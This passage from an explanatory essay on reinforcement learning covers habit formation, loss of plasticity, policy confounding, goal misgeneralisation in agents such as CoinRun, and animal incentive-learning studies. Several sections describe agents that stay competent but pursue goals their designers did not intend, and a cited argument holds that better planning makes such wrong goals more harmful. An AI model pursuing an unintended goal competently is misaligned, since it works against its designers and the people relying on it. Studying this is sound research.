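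A critic can explain both why the habit persists and why it slowly declines. If the light has a stored value of −1 and the safe side is worth 0, jumping produces a prediction error of +1, the same as if it had prevented a real shock. This positive error, or relief, strengthens the jump. Each jump also brings the light's value closer to 0, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the relief falls to about 0.1 after ten jumps. After that, the effort of jumping is almost the only thing that works against the habit.

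In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) found a more persistent version in PPO agents. In one small grid world, a valuable goal lay behind a corridor lined with lava, and a goal worth 15% as much lay along an open path. Ordinary agents chose the valuable goal 73% of the time. Agents that also received a penalty whenever lava was in view stopped choosing the valuable goal altogether.

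Prasad then removed the penalty and continued training. The agents chose the valuable goal only 20% of the time on average, and the spread across the five runs matches what one full recovery and four failures would produce. An experiment with shocks on the short route to a goal gave the same figures. The safe route still worked, so the agents had no incentive to return to the short route and learn that it had become safe.

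Other unwanted habits disappeared in all five runs once Prasad removed their cause. Some agents had learned to keep returning to a checkpoint, and others to stay on a tile that gave a repeated bonus. When the rewards stopped, these agents were still going where the rewards had been, so they encountered the change. The labels in Prasad's paper, such as anxiety and addiction, are analogies that nobody has validated against patients. The contrast between the two kinds of habit doesn't depend on these labels, but the evidence for it comes from small grid worlds and few runs.

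### When the network cannot use new evidence

In the cases so far, the agent would have learned if it had tried the better option. Sometimes an agent collects the right evidence and still fails to improve, because its network has become bad at learning.

*Primacy bias* is a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) produced an extreme case in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated four-legged robot. Their agent trained repeatedly on past experience stored in a *replay buffer*. After its first 100 steps, they updated it 100,000 times on the data from those steps, then let it train normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

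They also took an agent that performed poorly because it had trained too much on each new step, and gave its stored experience to a fresh network. The fresh network improved rapidly, so the data was good enough and the problem was how the first network had learned from it.

*Loss of plasticity* is a broader term for a network's declining ability to learn anything new, and *AltNet* (2025) treats primacy bias as one form of it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated ant to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant did well until the first change and then got worse with each new floor. Even when the friction never changed, the ant's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every episode. Most of the network's units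 had become *dormant*, hardly responding to any input.

The failure occurred even when the floor did not change, so it is a different problem from an outdated habit. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented it by penalising large weights and continually replacing a few little-used units with randomly initialised ones.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, offer another explanation for the ant. Its policy picks a force for each joint and adds random variation with spread $\sigma$. As training shrinks $\sigma$, the gradients grow at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ and learning becomes unstable. (With two doors, the average gradient instead vanishes as the policy becomes confident.) When they made $\sigma$ in ordinary PPO change over training as it had under the weight penalty, the ant did as well as with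 the penalty itself. Much of what looked like the network losing its ability to learn may therefore have been a loss of exploration, at least on this benchmark.

SpireZero provides the best evidence that long training need not make a network worse at learning. In an early version trained with conventional step sizes, nearly half the units were dormant, and the network was far worse than an untrained one at fitting new targets. Wang and colleagues copied its behaviour into a fresh network and continued training with much smaller steps, each changing the policy about one-twentieth as much as usual. Billions of decisions later, none of the six agents had a dormant unit in its main layers. After the first update, a network that had trained for 3.5 billion decisions adapted as fast as a fresh copy of itself.

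That comparison separates ageing from habit. The fresh copy had new weights but the same preferences, so it should have adapted faster if old weights had been the obstacle. The comparison also explains why a network in good condition could ignore a restored card for 200 million decisions.

Larger steps slowed SpireZero's recovery from a habit, because even a batch of over 100,000 decisions gave little information about which way to move. Steps of a size typical for PPO cut a skilled agent's win rate from 73% to between 5% and 11%. But small steps are not always enough. When Grieco and colleagues reduced the ant's step size as $\sigma$ shrank, its performance no longer collapsed but stayed at about half the level other methods reached.

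Training can also fail for reasons other than plasticity loss. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on control tasks with added noise. Plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, and unstable value learning was the main cause of failure in the hardest noisy settings.

### Getting an agent to try again

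The simplest way to keep a habit correctable is to stop the policy from becoming too certain, which PPO can do with an *entropy bonus*, a bonus for varied choices. If the bonus has weight $c$ and the rewards are 1 and 0, the two-door policy settles at $\theta = 1/c$. When $c$ is 0.5, the person takes the kitchen door 88% of the time before the swap and goes to the empty study on the other 12% of visits, but after the swap the policy returns to indifference in about 37 updates. When $c$ is 0.1, the probability of taking the kitchen door settles at 0.99995, and the bonus gives almost no protection.

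It may be better to encourage exploration only when something seems to have changed. In *Tracking Drift*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) raised the bonus automatically when the critic's errors grew. Across 12 tasks with abrupt changes, this shortened PPO's average recovery from 12.1% to 8.4% of the training steps. The method suits changes that make outcomes worse than the critic predicts. It cannot react when an abandoned option improves, because the agent no longer tries that option and so the critic makes no new errors about it. SpireZero and Prasad's avoidant agents both remained avoidant despite training with a fixed entropy bonus.

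Another approach is to give rare successes more influence. Mei and Osband weight each update by its advantage and by how improbable the action was, which reduces the influence of rare bad actions. Their method escaped much faster in the three-action example, where ordinary updates took over 7,000 steps. They proved that it always finds the best action when every state has its own parameters, but found a counterexample for networks that share parameters between states. The method can help only after the agent has tried the better action by chance.

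Resets deal with a network that has stopped learning. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reinitialised the last layers, or sometimes the whole network, and kept the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised one method's typical score from 501 to 656. However, *AltNet* points out that full resets cause sharp temporary drops in performance, which could be dangerous for a robot in use. Emptying the buffer at each reset badly hurt performance in these unchanging tasks, but after a change, the reset network would relearn the old habit from a buffer full of old experience.

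Resetting only the randomness of the policy avoids some of this. Grieco and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach for targets, locked one of its joints and continued training. When they reset $\sigma$ to its initial value before continuing, the arm learned to manage without the joint within 100 iterations. On a real arm, the resulting policy clearly outperformed three policies trained with different entropy bonuses and no reset, although the comparison included only one trained policy per method.

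The most direct remedy is to force the agent to retry what it avoids. Prasad first tried rewarding agents for reaching the avoided route, but this failed because they never went there and so never received the reward. Penalising the safe route worked. Prasad gradually reduced the penalty to zero, and afterwards the agents chose the previously avoided route 93% of the time in the lava experiment and 90% in the shock experiment.

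Forced practice can also teach strategies that random exploration would hardly ever find. If a strategy needs two unusual choices and the agent makes each 1% of the time, it will try the pair about once in 10,000 games. SpireZero almost never took cards that are useful only in combination, although strong human players often do. Wang and colleagues made one agent take a whole family of cards in half its training games, without training it to imitate those forced choices. In its other games, it began to choose the cards itself, first one that works alone, then one that needs the first, and then one that needs both.

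In these experiments, the researchers knew which options were worth retrying. An engineer who doesn't know this would have to make the agent retry much of what it has given up, including many options that are still bad.

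## How narrow experience makes deep networks ignore what matters

SpireZero kept ignoring a restored card because it no longer tried playing it. A network can also stop using part of its input. The third premise of the argument for brittleness concerns only the input that the agent uses, so it then holds even though the agent receives all the information it needs.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, give the example of an office robot that fetches either coffee or photocopies. The quickest way to the coffee machine is along a corridor, so the robot enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee but comes back with a photocopy. It still has the order for coffee, but every earlier visit to that room was for copies, so it has learned to act on which room it is in and ignore the order.

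### A location that replaces a signal

They call the cause *policy confounding*. The agent's own policy creates a correlation between things it observes, and the network comes to rely on that correlation. Their main example is a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze, where a green or purple signal indicates which of two goals at the far end is the right one. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong goal, and −0.1 for each step. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its input also includes its recent observations, so the signal is still available when it has to choose a goal.

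A trained agent moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows the upper or lower row to the goal. Early in training, when its moves are mostly random, the row it is in is almost unrelated to the signal. Once it has learned the shortest routes, it is in the upper row only when the signal was green. Location now predicts the reward as well as the signal does, so after the first step the network can ignore the signal without losing any reward.

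To define this formally, let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the network uses. The policy confounds $\Phi$ if

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\text{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if there is a similar mismatch in what happens next. The left side is the reward when the agent gets into this situation by following its policy. The right side is the reward when someone puts it there, whatever came before. At the green goal, the left side is 1, but the right side can be 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

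Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in the ordinary maze and tested them in one with a patch of ice that pushed them from one row into the other. The goals and rewards stayed the same, and the agents could have reached every position in the ordinary maze too. An agent that remembers the signal can still choose the correct goal, but one that uses only its location goes to the wrong one. Averaged over ten training runs, scores in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents settled into their usual routes.

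The researchers also changed only the signal in the network's input and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong influence near the end of the upper row, where the network chose a goal. By 100,000 steps, this influence had disappeared, although the signal still mattered at the start. The network had learned to use the signal at the choice point and later stopped. The falling scores are weaker evidence of this because they could have had other causes.

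The problem also occurs in tasks that don't require memory. In another maze, called Diversion, the input always showed which row the agent was in, but the agent's usual route stayed in the top row. PPO therefore learned to ignore the row, and it failed when a diversion sent the agent to the bottom one.

DQN did much better because it trains on a replay buffer, and a large buffer still contains trips from earlier policies that wandered around the maze. The table shows what happened in the Frozen T-Maze after the agents had settled on their routes.

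| Agent | Performance on the ice |
|---|---|
| PPO | Gets worse |
| PPO, with a random action replacing its choice 20% of the time | Stays good |
| DQN, with its last 100,000 experiences | Stays good |
| DQN, with its last 10,000 experiences | Gets worse |
| DQN, with its last 10,000 experiences and 10% random actions | Stays good |

These remedies have limits. A buffer discards its oldest experience first, so a larger one may only postpone the problem. Random actions can be dangerous for a real robot, and too many of them change which behaviour is best. They also failed in a third maze, Key2Door, where the agent had to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training it always started near the key, so even an erratic agent probably had the key by the time it approached the door. When it started near the door instead, it went to the door without the key.

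A critic can help in some cases. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) analyses the effect of subtracting the critic's estimate from the return during training. Suppose a network uses only the agent's location, and the agent has the key on 99% of its visits to a spot near the door. Going on to the door earns 1 with the key and 0 without it. If training weights each action by its return, every ordinary visit strengthens the move towards the door with a weight of 1, and the rare visit without the key contributes nothing. The critic's estimate for this spot is 0.99. Subtracting it gives the ordinary visit a weight of 0.01 and the rare one −0.99, so the visit that shows the key matters now counts 99 times as much as an ordinary one.

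In three simple environments, agents whose training subtracted a critic's estimate from the action values coped with unfamiliar routes, while agents trained on the unadjusted values did not. But PPO also subtracts a critic's estimate, and it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau found that the batch size and the way training rescales the advantages can significantly affect which information the network learns to use. A critic can also only give more weight to rare visits if they occur during training.

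### Agents that fail at easier games

Researchers have long suspected that Atari agents rely on shortcuts like these. In 2018, Machado and colleagues pointed out that the games ran identically every time, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of actions. That year, Farebrother and colleagues showed that DQN agents generalised badly to harder versions of their games. But a low score on a harder game doesn't by itself show that an agent relies on shortcuts, because any player might do worse on it.

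Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore made most of their altered games easier than the originals, or at least no harder. They edited the games' memory while the games ran, for example to stop all the cars in a road-crossing game. They then tested six kinds of agent, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, another actor-critic method, on about 30 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games and did no further training on the variations.

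About 130 people also took part, each playing one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. Their scores rose in 13 games. Scores fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the variation added police cars that constantly chased the player, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changed the maze.

All six kinds of agent did much worse overall on the variations. Even IMPALA, the best of them, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people played, and almost all of it in some.

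| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Boxing*: the agent's character is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Space Invaders*: the shields are three pixels further right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

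In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can use it to estimate the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents do this, although maps of what influenced their choices also highlighted the ball. When the opponent stands still, its paddle no longer indicates the ball's height. The shortcut resembles the one in the T-Maze, except that here the game's programmers created the correlation.

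However, IMPALA's average score on the variations was still above that of expert human players, and its score in *Star Gunner* rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the enemy flyers were kept still. SCoBots, agents that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels and choose actions with decision trees, lost only about 20% of their performance overall. Other agents given information about objects coped with new colours but failed on most changes to how the games worked.

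The gap between people and agents is real, but the study probably exaggerates its typical size. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 games for the human test partly because most agents had done badly on those variations. The people were also beginners who could keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights were fixed. A fairer comparison would also give the agents 15 minutes of training on each variation. Even so, one agent that had mastered boxing scored below zero when its character turned red, which a lack of practice at the game hardly explains.

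### Lost competence and wrong goals

A score of 0 in *Kangaroo* could have different causes. The player can earn points by punching monkeys as well as by reaching the kangaroo's joey. With no monkeys on the screen, an agent that had learned to look for them would have nothing to punch, whereas one confused by the unfamiliar screen might move around aimlessly. Blüml and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to put fighting before rescuing the joey.

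*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separates these two kinds of failure. An agent can lose its competence and get stuck or act at random, or it can remain competent but pursue something other than what its designers intended, which the paper calls *goal misgeneralisation*. In the house example, someone who has lost competence bumps into the walls after a flatmate repaints the hall, while someone with the wrong goal walks past a snack on the hall table and opens an empty fridge.

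Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used *CoinRun*, a game in which the player jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. They trained PPO agents on many different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles and enemies well, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To illustrate lost competence in the same game, the researchers changed the image's contrast.

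The coin still had some influence on the agents, which missed it somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible. But by training on varied levels, they had learned to deal with obstacles without learning what the reward was for. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it far less often. Variation doesn't always solve the problem, however. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomly generated grid worlds still learned wrong goals.

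Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, using 950 images from different stages of the levels. It gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor headed for the states the critic valued most, the researchers made the wall at the end permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so such an actor would have stopped there. Instead, it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the wall. Even a critic that had learned to value the coin might therefore have left the actor with the wrong goal.

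Another of their games looks more like outcome devaluation. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward.

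"Goal" has a weaker meaning here than in psychology. Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as goal-directed if a reward function explains it better than an arbitrary policy does. They tested this definition on sample routes through a small grid. A route that led efficiently to the goal's old location had more than a 99.9% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 7% for a route that followed a memorised path and got stuck when the starting point moved. An agent can pass this test without predicting the outcomes of its actions. Running to the end of a *CoinRun* level after the coin has moved is habitual by the psychologists' definition, even if the agent jumps skilfully.

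The distinction matters for safety because an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to bring about much worse outcomes. The *CoinRun* agents also complicate the usual picture of a brittle habit, in which behaviour breaks down when conditions change, because they remained flexible in almost every respect except where they went.

### Goals that outlast their training

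*CoinRun* agents trained on one task, but many AI systems go through several stages of training with different objectives. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how earlier stages affect what an agent later pursues. Its PPO agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 12 trained on a single object and 96 trained on one object and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and the objects included colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

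The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training gave them no basis for choosing between two objects. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent using a system like chess ratings, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

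Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect of any feature. An agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest effect.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The second stage contained no blue diamonds, so the agent never had a chance to learn that they no longer brought a reward. Someone who keeps opening an empty fridge does get that chance, because they experience the disappointment.

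When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also interfered with learning in the second. When an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, it came to value red even more. But it learned much less about crosses than an agent that started with the red cross, because it could already find its new goal by looking for red.

Brown and Young reproduced these effects with a model that adds a value for an object's colour to one for its shape. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, and training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape by equal amounts until the two values add up to 2.

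| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. The red cross is therefore already worth 1, so the second stage adds only 0.5 each to red and cross. Even after learning to fetch red crosses, the agent values a red diamond more. Animals show a similar effect called *blocking*. If a light already predicts food, they learn little about a tone that is later presented with the light.

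The full model, which lets some features affect learning more than others, correctly predicted which object agents preferred in about 88% of comparisons, again leaving out near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77%, and one that used both stages but not their order was correct in 87%. So an agent's earlier training clearly matters, but the order of the stages usually makes little difference.

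These results come from one algorithm and one type of network in small mazes, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. The preference for shape probably comes from the agents' convolutional networks, which show the same bias when they classify images. Early goals may well persist in other settings too, because later training that leaves out the old goal does little to make an agent unlearn it.

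### Is model-free learning to blame?

Most of these failures seem to come from training neural networks on narrow data. Model-free learning doesn't cause them by itself, and they can occur without it. An entirely model-free agent can avoid learning to ignore the signal in the T-Maze if it uses a look-up table, because the table has a separate entry for each combination of signal and location. DQN is model-free, like PPO, but it coped with the ice when its training data was varied enough.

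Robots that learn from demonstrations, without any reward, can fail in the same way. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but the horizontal one appeared more often with a white background. Against a white background, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two large robot-control models, OpenVLA and π0, also did substantially worse when the lighting, table texture or arrangement of objects was unfamiliar.

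Reinforcement learning can make the training data narrower. A set of demonstrations stays the same during training, but a reinforcement learning agent collects its own experience, which becomes less varied as its policy settles. This especially affects PPO, because it trains only on recent behaviour. A model-based agent that learns from its own experience could have the same problem.

Blüml and colleagues tested only model-free agents, and the maze and *CoinRun* experiments used PPO or DQN, so these experiments don't show how model-based agents would do. A planner with a correct model of the T-Maze would remember the signal and reach the right goal after slipping on the ice. But if it had learned its model from an agent that never left its usual routes, the model might predict a reward at whichever goal was nearest, and the planner would then make the same mistake as PPO.

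*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that better planning could make a wrong goal more harmful. An agent that better predicts the results of its actions should stay competent more often in new situations, but if its model of reward is wrong, it will also pursue the wrong thing more effectively. A *CoinRun* planner that predicted every jump perfectly but expected the reward at the end wall would run past the coin and die less often on the way. To learn that the coin matters, it would still need some levels where the coin was away from the wall.

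## Adding the current goal or need to the input

The argument that habits are brittle holds only if nothing in the agent's input signals the change. A full stomach is such a signal, and an agent that can feel it may learn to act on it. Suppose the person in the hall can now sense whether they are hungry or full. The snack is worth 1 when they are hungry and 0 when they are full, while the book is always worth a third. They practise with both doors, on some days hungry and on others full. Each visit changes only the values stored for their current state.

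| In the hall | Going to the kitchen | Going to the study | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.9 | 0.3 | Kitchen |
| Full | 0 | 0.3 | Study |

One day the person eats out and comes home full. They read the second row instead of the first and go straight to the study. They do this without predicting what is in the kitchen or changing any stored value. Without hunger in the input, the same practice would have given the kitchen door a single average value. If they were hungry half the time, that value would be 0.45, and they would always go to the kitchen.

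So model-free learning can produce behaviour that changes with the current need, as the alignment writers claim. This takes extra practice, because the person must learn two sets of values. With ten needs, each either high or low, there would be 1,024 sets. A table that large is impractical, so the agent needs a network that can apply what it learned under one combination of needs to others.

*Neural networks with motivation* (2019) describes an agent that moved between rooms supplying four resources, such as food and water. A small network controlled the agent, and its input included the agent's current need for each resource. Each need fell to zero when the agent entered the right room, then grew again. The network learned from the ordinary Q-learning error. Changing how the needs grew could produce patterns resembling bingeing, addiction and withdrawal.

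By the psychologists' definition, the person's behaviour is no longer a habit with respect to fullness, because it adjusts when fullness makes the snack worthless. It is still a habit with respect to changes they have not practised, such as falling ill from the snack at a friend's house.

### Half hungry, a new snack and a spoiled one

Let hunger $h$ run from 0 to 1, and suppose the person has practised only at the two ends. A table has no entry for $h = 0.5$, while a network will produce some value, but its training does not determine which. The simplest guess is a straight line, $0.9h$, which makes the kitchen worth 0.45 to a half-hungry person, so they go there.

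The straight-line estimate may be wrong. If the snack's real worth is $h^2$, the kitchen is worth only $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$ at half hunger, and the study is better. The straight line makes the person switch to the kitchen at $h = 0.33$ instead of 0.58. If they also practise at half hunger and the network joins the three points with straight lines, they switch at 0.56, so one extra training condition removes most of the error.

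The network must also generalise when a snack is new. Suppose the snack's packet is on the hall table. If it resembles the packets of familiar snacks, the network may give the kitchen roughly the right value, but if the resemblance is misleading, the value will be wrong. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a forum post on the neuroscience of motivation, describes a similar case in rats. Rats trained while hungry had to taste concentrated sugar-water while thirsty before thirst made them work harder for it. They did not need this experience with dilute sugar-water, probably because it tasted like the plain water they had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

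Suppose the snack has spoiled, but nothing in the hall looks or smells different. The policy receives the same input whether the snack is fresh or spoiled, so no amount of training can teach it to treat the two cases differently. The best it can do is choose the action with the highest average value. If a spoiled snack is worth 0 and a fraction $q$ of snacks are spoiled, the kitchen is worth $0.9(1-q)$ on average to a hungry person, who should go there unless more than two thirds of snacks are spoiled. A planner with the same information could do no better.

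| Change | Signal in the hall | What the right choice requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry to full, after practice in both | Yes | Reading out a different stored value |
| Half hungry | Yes | Generalising between practised levels |
| New snack with a visible packet | Yes | Generalising from similar snacks |
| Spoiled snack that seems normal | No | More information |

### What rats have to taste first

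The alignment writers also say that well-trained habits have adjusted to the animal's goals in experiments. The most relevant experiments concern *incentive learning*, which Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and others have studied since the late 1980s. They found that an animal must often consume a food or drink in a new bodily state before its actions reflect what the food or drink is worth in that state.

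Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, alternated 32 rats between thirst and free access to water for six days. Half the rats tasted a sweet drink on the thirsty days and half on the days with free water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Before the test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked. The lever produced nothing during the test. The table gives the rats' presses during the test as a percentage of their presses in the last training session.

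| State when first tasting the drink | Tested thirsty | Tested not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

The rats in the bottom right-hand cell pressed significantly less than the other three groups, which did not differ reliably from one another. Quenching a rat's thirst therefore reduced its pressing only if it had already tried the drink when it wasn't thirsty.

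This is strong evidence against a simple stored value for pressing, even one that takes thirst as an input. None of the rats had ever pressed the lever when they weren't thirsty, so they couldn't have learned a separate value for pressing in that state from experience. Those that adjusted must have combined two facts they had learned at different times: the drink is worth little without thirst, and the lever produces the drink. Similarly, someone might find a snack unappealing on a full stomach at a friend's house, later discover the same snack in their own kitchen, and then avoid the kitchen when full.

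Another experiment checked that the rats connected each drink to a particular action. Thirty-six rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. They had previously tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not. When Lopez and colleagues tested them without thirst, the rats cut back more on the action that had earned the drink they had tasted without thirst. A general link between the test chamber and sweet drinks could not explain this difference, because the rats had received both drinks there.

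Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, list similar findings for food, drug states, warmth and sex, and treat incentive learning as part of goal-directed action. The forum post on motivation explains incentive learning with a learned value function that takes both thirst and a thought as inputs. When a thirsty rat thinks of pressing the lever and drinking, this function acts as a critic and scores the predicted outcome, much as AlphaZero's critic scores positions in a search.

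Daw and colleagues suggest instead that a change in need makes the goal-directed system less certain of the food's value, so the habit system takes over until the animal tastes the food again. If so, animals with the habit system disabled should adjust without tasting the food again, which the usual account does not predict. On either account, the animals that adjust are using goal-directed control, so incentive learning is not evidence that habits are flexible.

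Some behaviour changes without such tasting. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever and then open a flap to get food. When he tested them full, those that had never eaten the food while full still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. In an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, rats learned to avoid an object that appeared before a squirt of very salty water. After injections that made them crave salt for the first time, they approached the object almost immediately. The forum post suggests that rats have innate responses to some needs, but that these work mainly when the outcome is imminent.

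### Needs and overtrained habits

These rats had little training at the lever. In *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, a manuscript from about 2006, Niv, Dayan and Joel tested other rats after 15 sessions on a schedule that encourages habits. In one experiment, hungry rats learned to press for sugar-water. The experimenters then made some of them thirsty instead. The thirsty rats pressed less for the sugar-water than the hungry ones, although both groups later drank similar amounts when it was freely available.

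In the other experiment, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty learned to press for either sugar pellets or sugar-water. Thirst made rats drink more of the sugar-water but not press more for it. Niv and colleagues conclude that a need affects a habit in two ways, regardless of what the habit earns. Any strong need makes the animal more active, and any change of need makes the situation less like the one in which the habit formed. The second effect matters for neural networks too. If a policy is trained only on inputs that signal hunger, an input that signals fullness is unfamiliar, and the policy may respond to it unpredictably. But each group had only four to seven rats, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect of the outcome's value.

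Experiments published in 1995 suggest that such behaviour can still be corrected. After long training, eating some pellets while full was no longer enough to make rats press the lever less when full, but eating more of them was. This resistance came more from having eaten so many pellets while hungry than from practice at the lever. The rats seem to have needed more evidence of what the pellets were worth to them when full. They got it by eating, without practising the lever press, so this again looks more like goal-directed control than a flexible habit.

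None of these experiments had the animals practise the action in both bodily states, as the person in the hall did. *Effect of Oxytocin on Hunger Discrimination* (Head, Jewett and colleagues, 2019) came closer. Its rats had to press one lever after 22 hours without food and another after 2 hours. The correct lever produced the same pellets in both states, and the wrong one brought eight seconds of darkness. The rats needed 90 sessions on average to choose correctly at least 80% of the time on eight days out of ten.

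This shows that rats can learn to use hunger as a cue for which action will produce food, but not whether they have a separate tendency for each bodily state or predict which lever will work. Head and colleagues then gave hungry rats the hormone oxytocin, at doses that had reduced eating in an earlier test. The rats pressed more slowly but still chose the lever they had learned to press when hungry. The cue therefore seems to have been the feeling of hunger, which the hormone left intact.

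Brain recordings suggest that learned values can also depend on needs. Daw and colleagues had predicted in 2005 that dopamine responses to a cue would not change when an animal's needs changed after training, because the responses reflect stored values. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues trained mice to respond to one tone for food and another for water. Hungry mice had larger dopamine responses to the food tone, and thirsty mice to the water tone. Activating hunger-promoting neurons in well-fed mice strengthened the response to the food tone but not the water tone.

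A critic with hunger as an input would behave this way. However, the mice had trained while short of both food and water and could still earn both during the test, so they may have learned what each tone was worth in each state. The result therefore does not refute the prediction outright. A stricter test would measure a mouse's first response to a tone in a state it had never experienced during training.

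### Goals as inputs

Hunger is one example of a more general input, the current goal $g$. Researchers write the value as $V(s,g)$ and the policy as $\pi(a|s,g)$, and call agents that use them *goal-conditioned*. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind introduced *universal value function approximators*, networks that estimate values for many states and goals at once. The learning rule hardly changes:

$$\delta = r_g + \gamma V(s',g) - V(s,g)$$

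Here $r_g$ is the reward for pursuing goal $g$. It might be 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

In the house, getting the snack and reading the book each take two steps from the hall, so both goals have a value of 0.9 there. The person can multiply this by what each outcome is currently worth, which gives $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ for the snack and $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.3$ for the book. If the snack then makes them ill elsewhere, they can set its worth to 0 and choose the book without practising the trip again. But this involves predicting an outcome and evaluating it, which is a short form of look-ahead. A goal-conditioned policy only pursues the goal it is given, so something else has to choose that goal.

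The successor representation also separates reaching a place from what is there, but it assumes the agent will keep behaving as it did before, whereas a goal-conditioned value assumes it will head for the goal. If a person has practised going to the cellar as a goal, they can fetch a cake that appears there, even if they rarely went there before. But if a builder moves the passage to the pantry, the stored value and policy for reaching the pantry become outdated. Adding goals to the input therefore helps with changes in what is worth having, but much less with unsignalled changes in how to get it.

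Practising every goal separately would take a long time. *Hindsight experience replay*, a method from 2017, uses failed attempts at one goal as practice for another. If the person sets out for the pantry but ends up in the study, training can treat the trip as a successful attempt to reach the study.

In 2025, a team from Princeton University and the Warsaw University of Technology trained goal-conditioned networks with up to 1,024 layers, compared with the usual two to five. The agents received no demonstrations or designed rewards and learned by trying to reach goals in simulated movement and object-handling tasks. The added depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. This is good evidence that larger networks can learn to reach many more goals, but it does not show that they would still reach them if the routes changed without warning.

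### How much variety is enough

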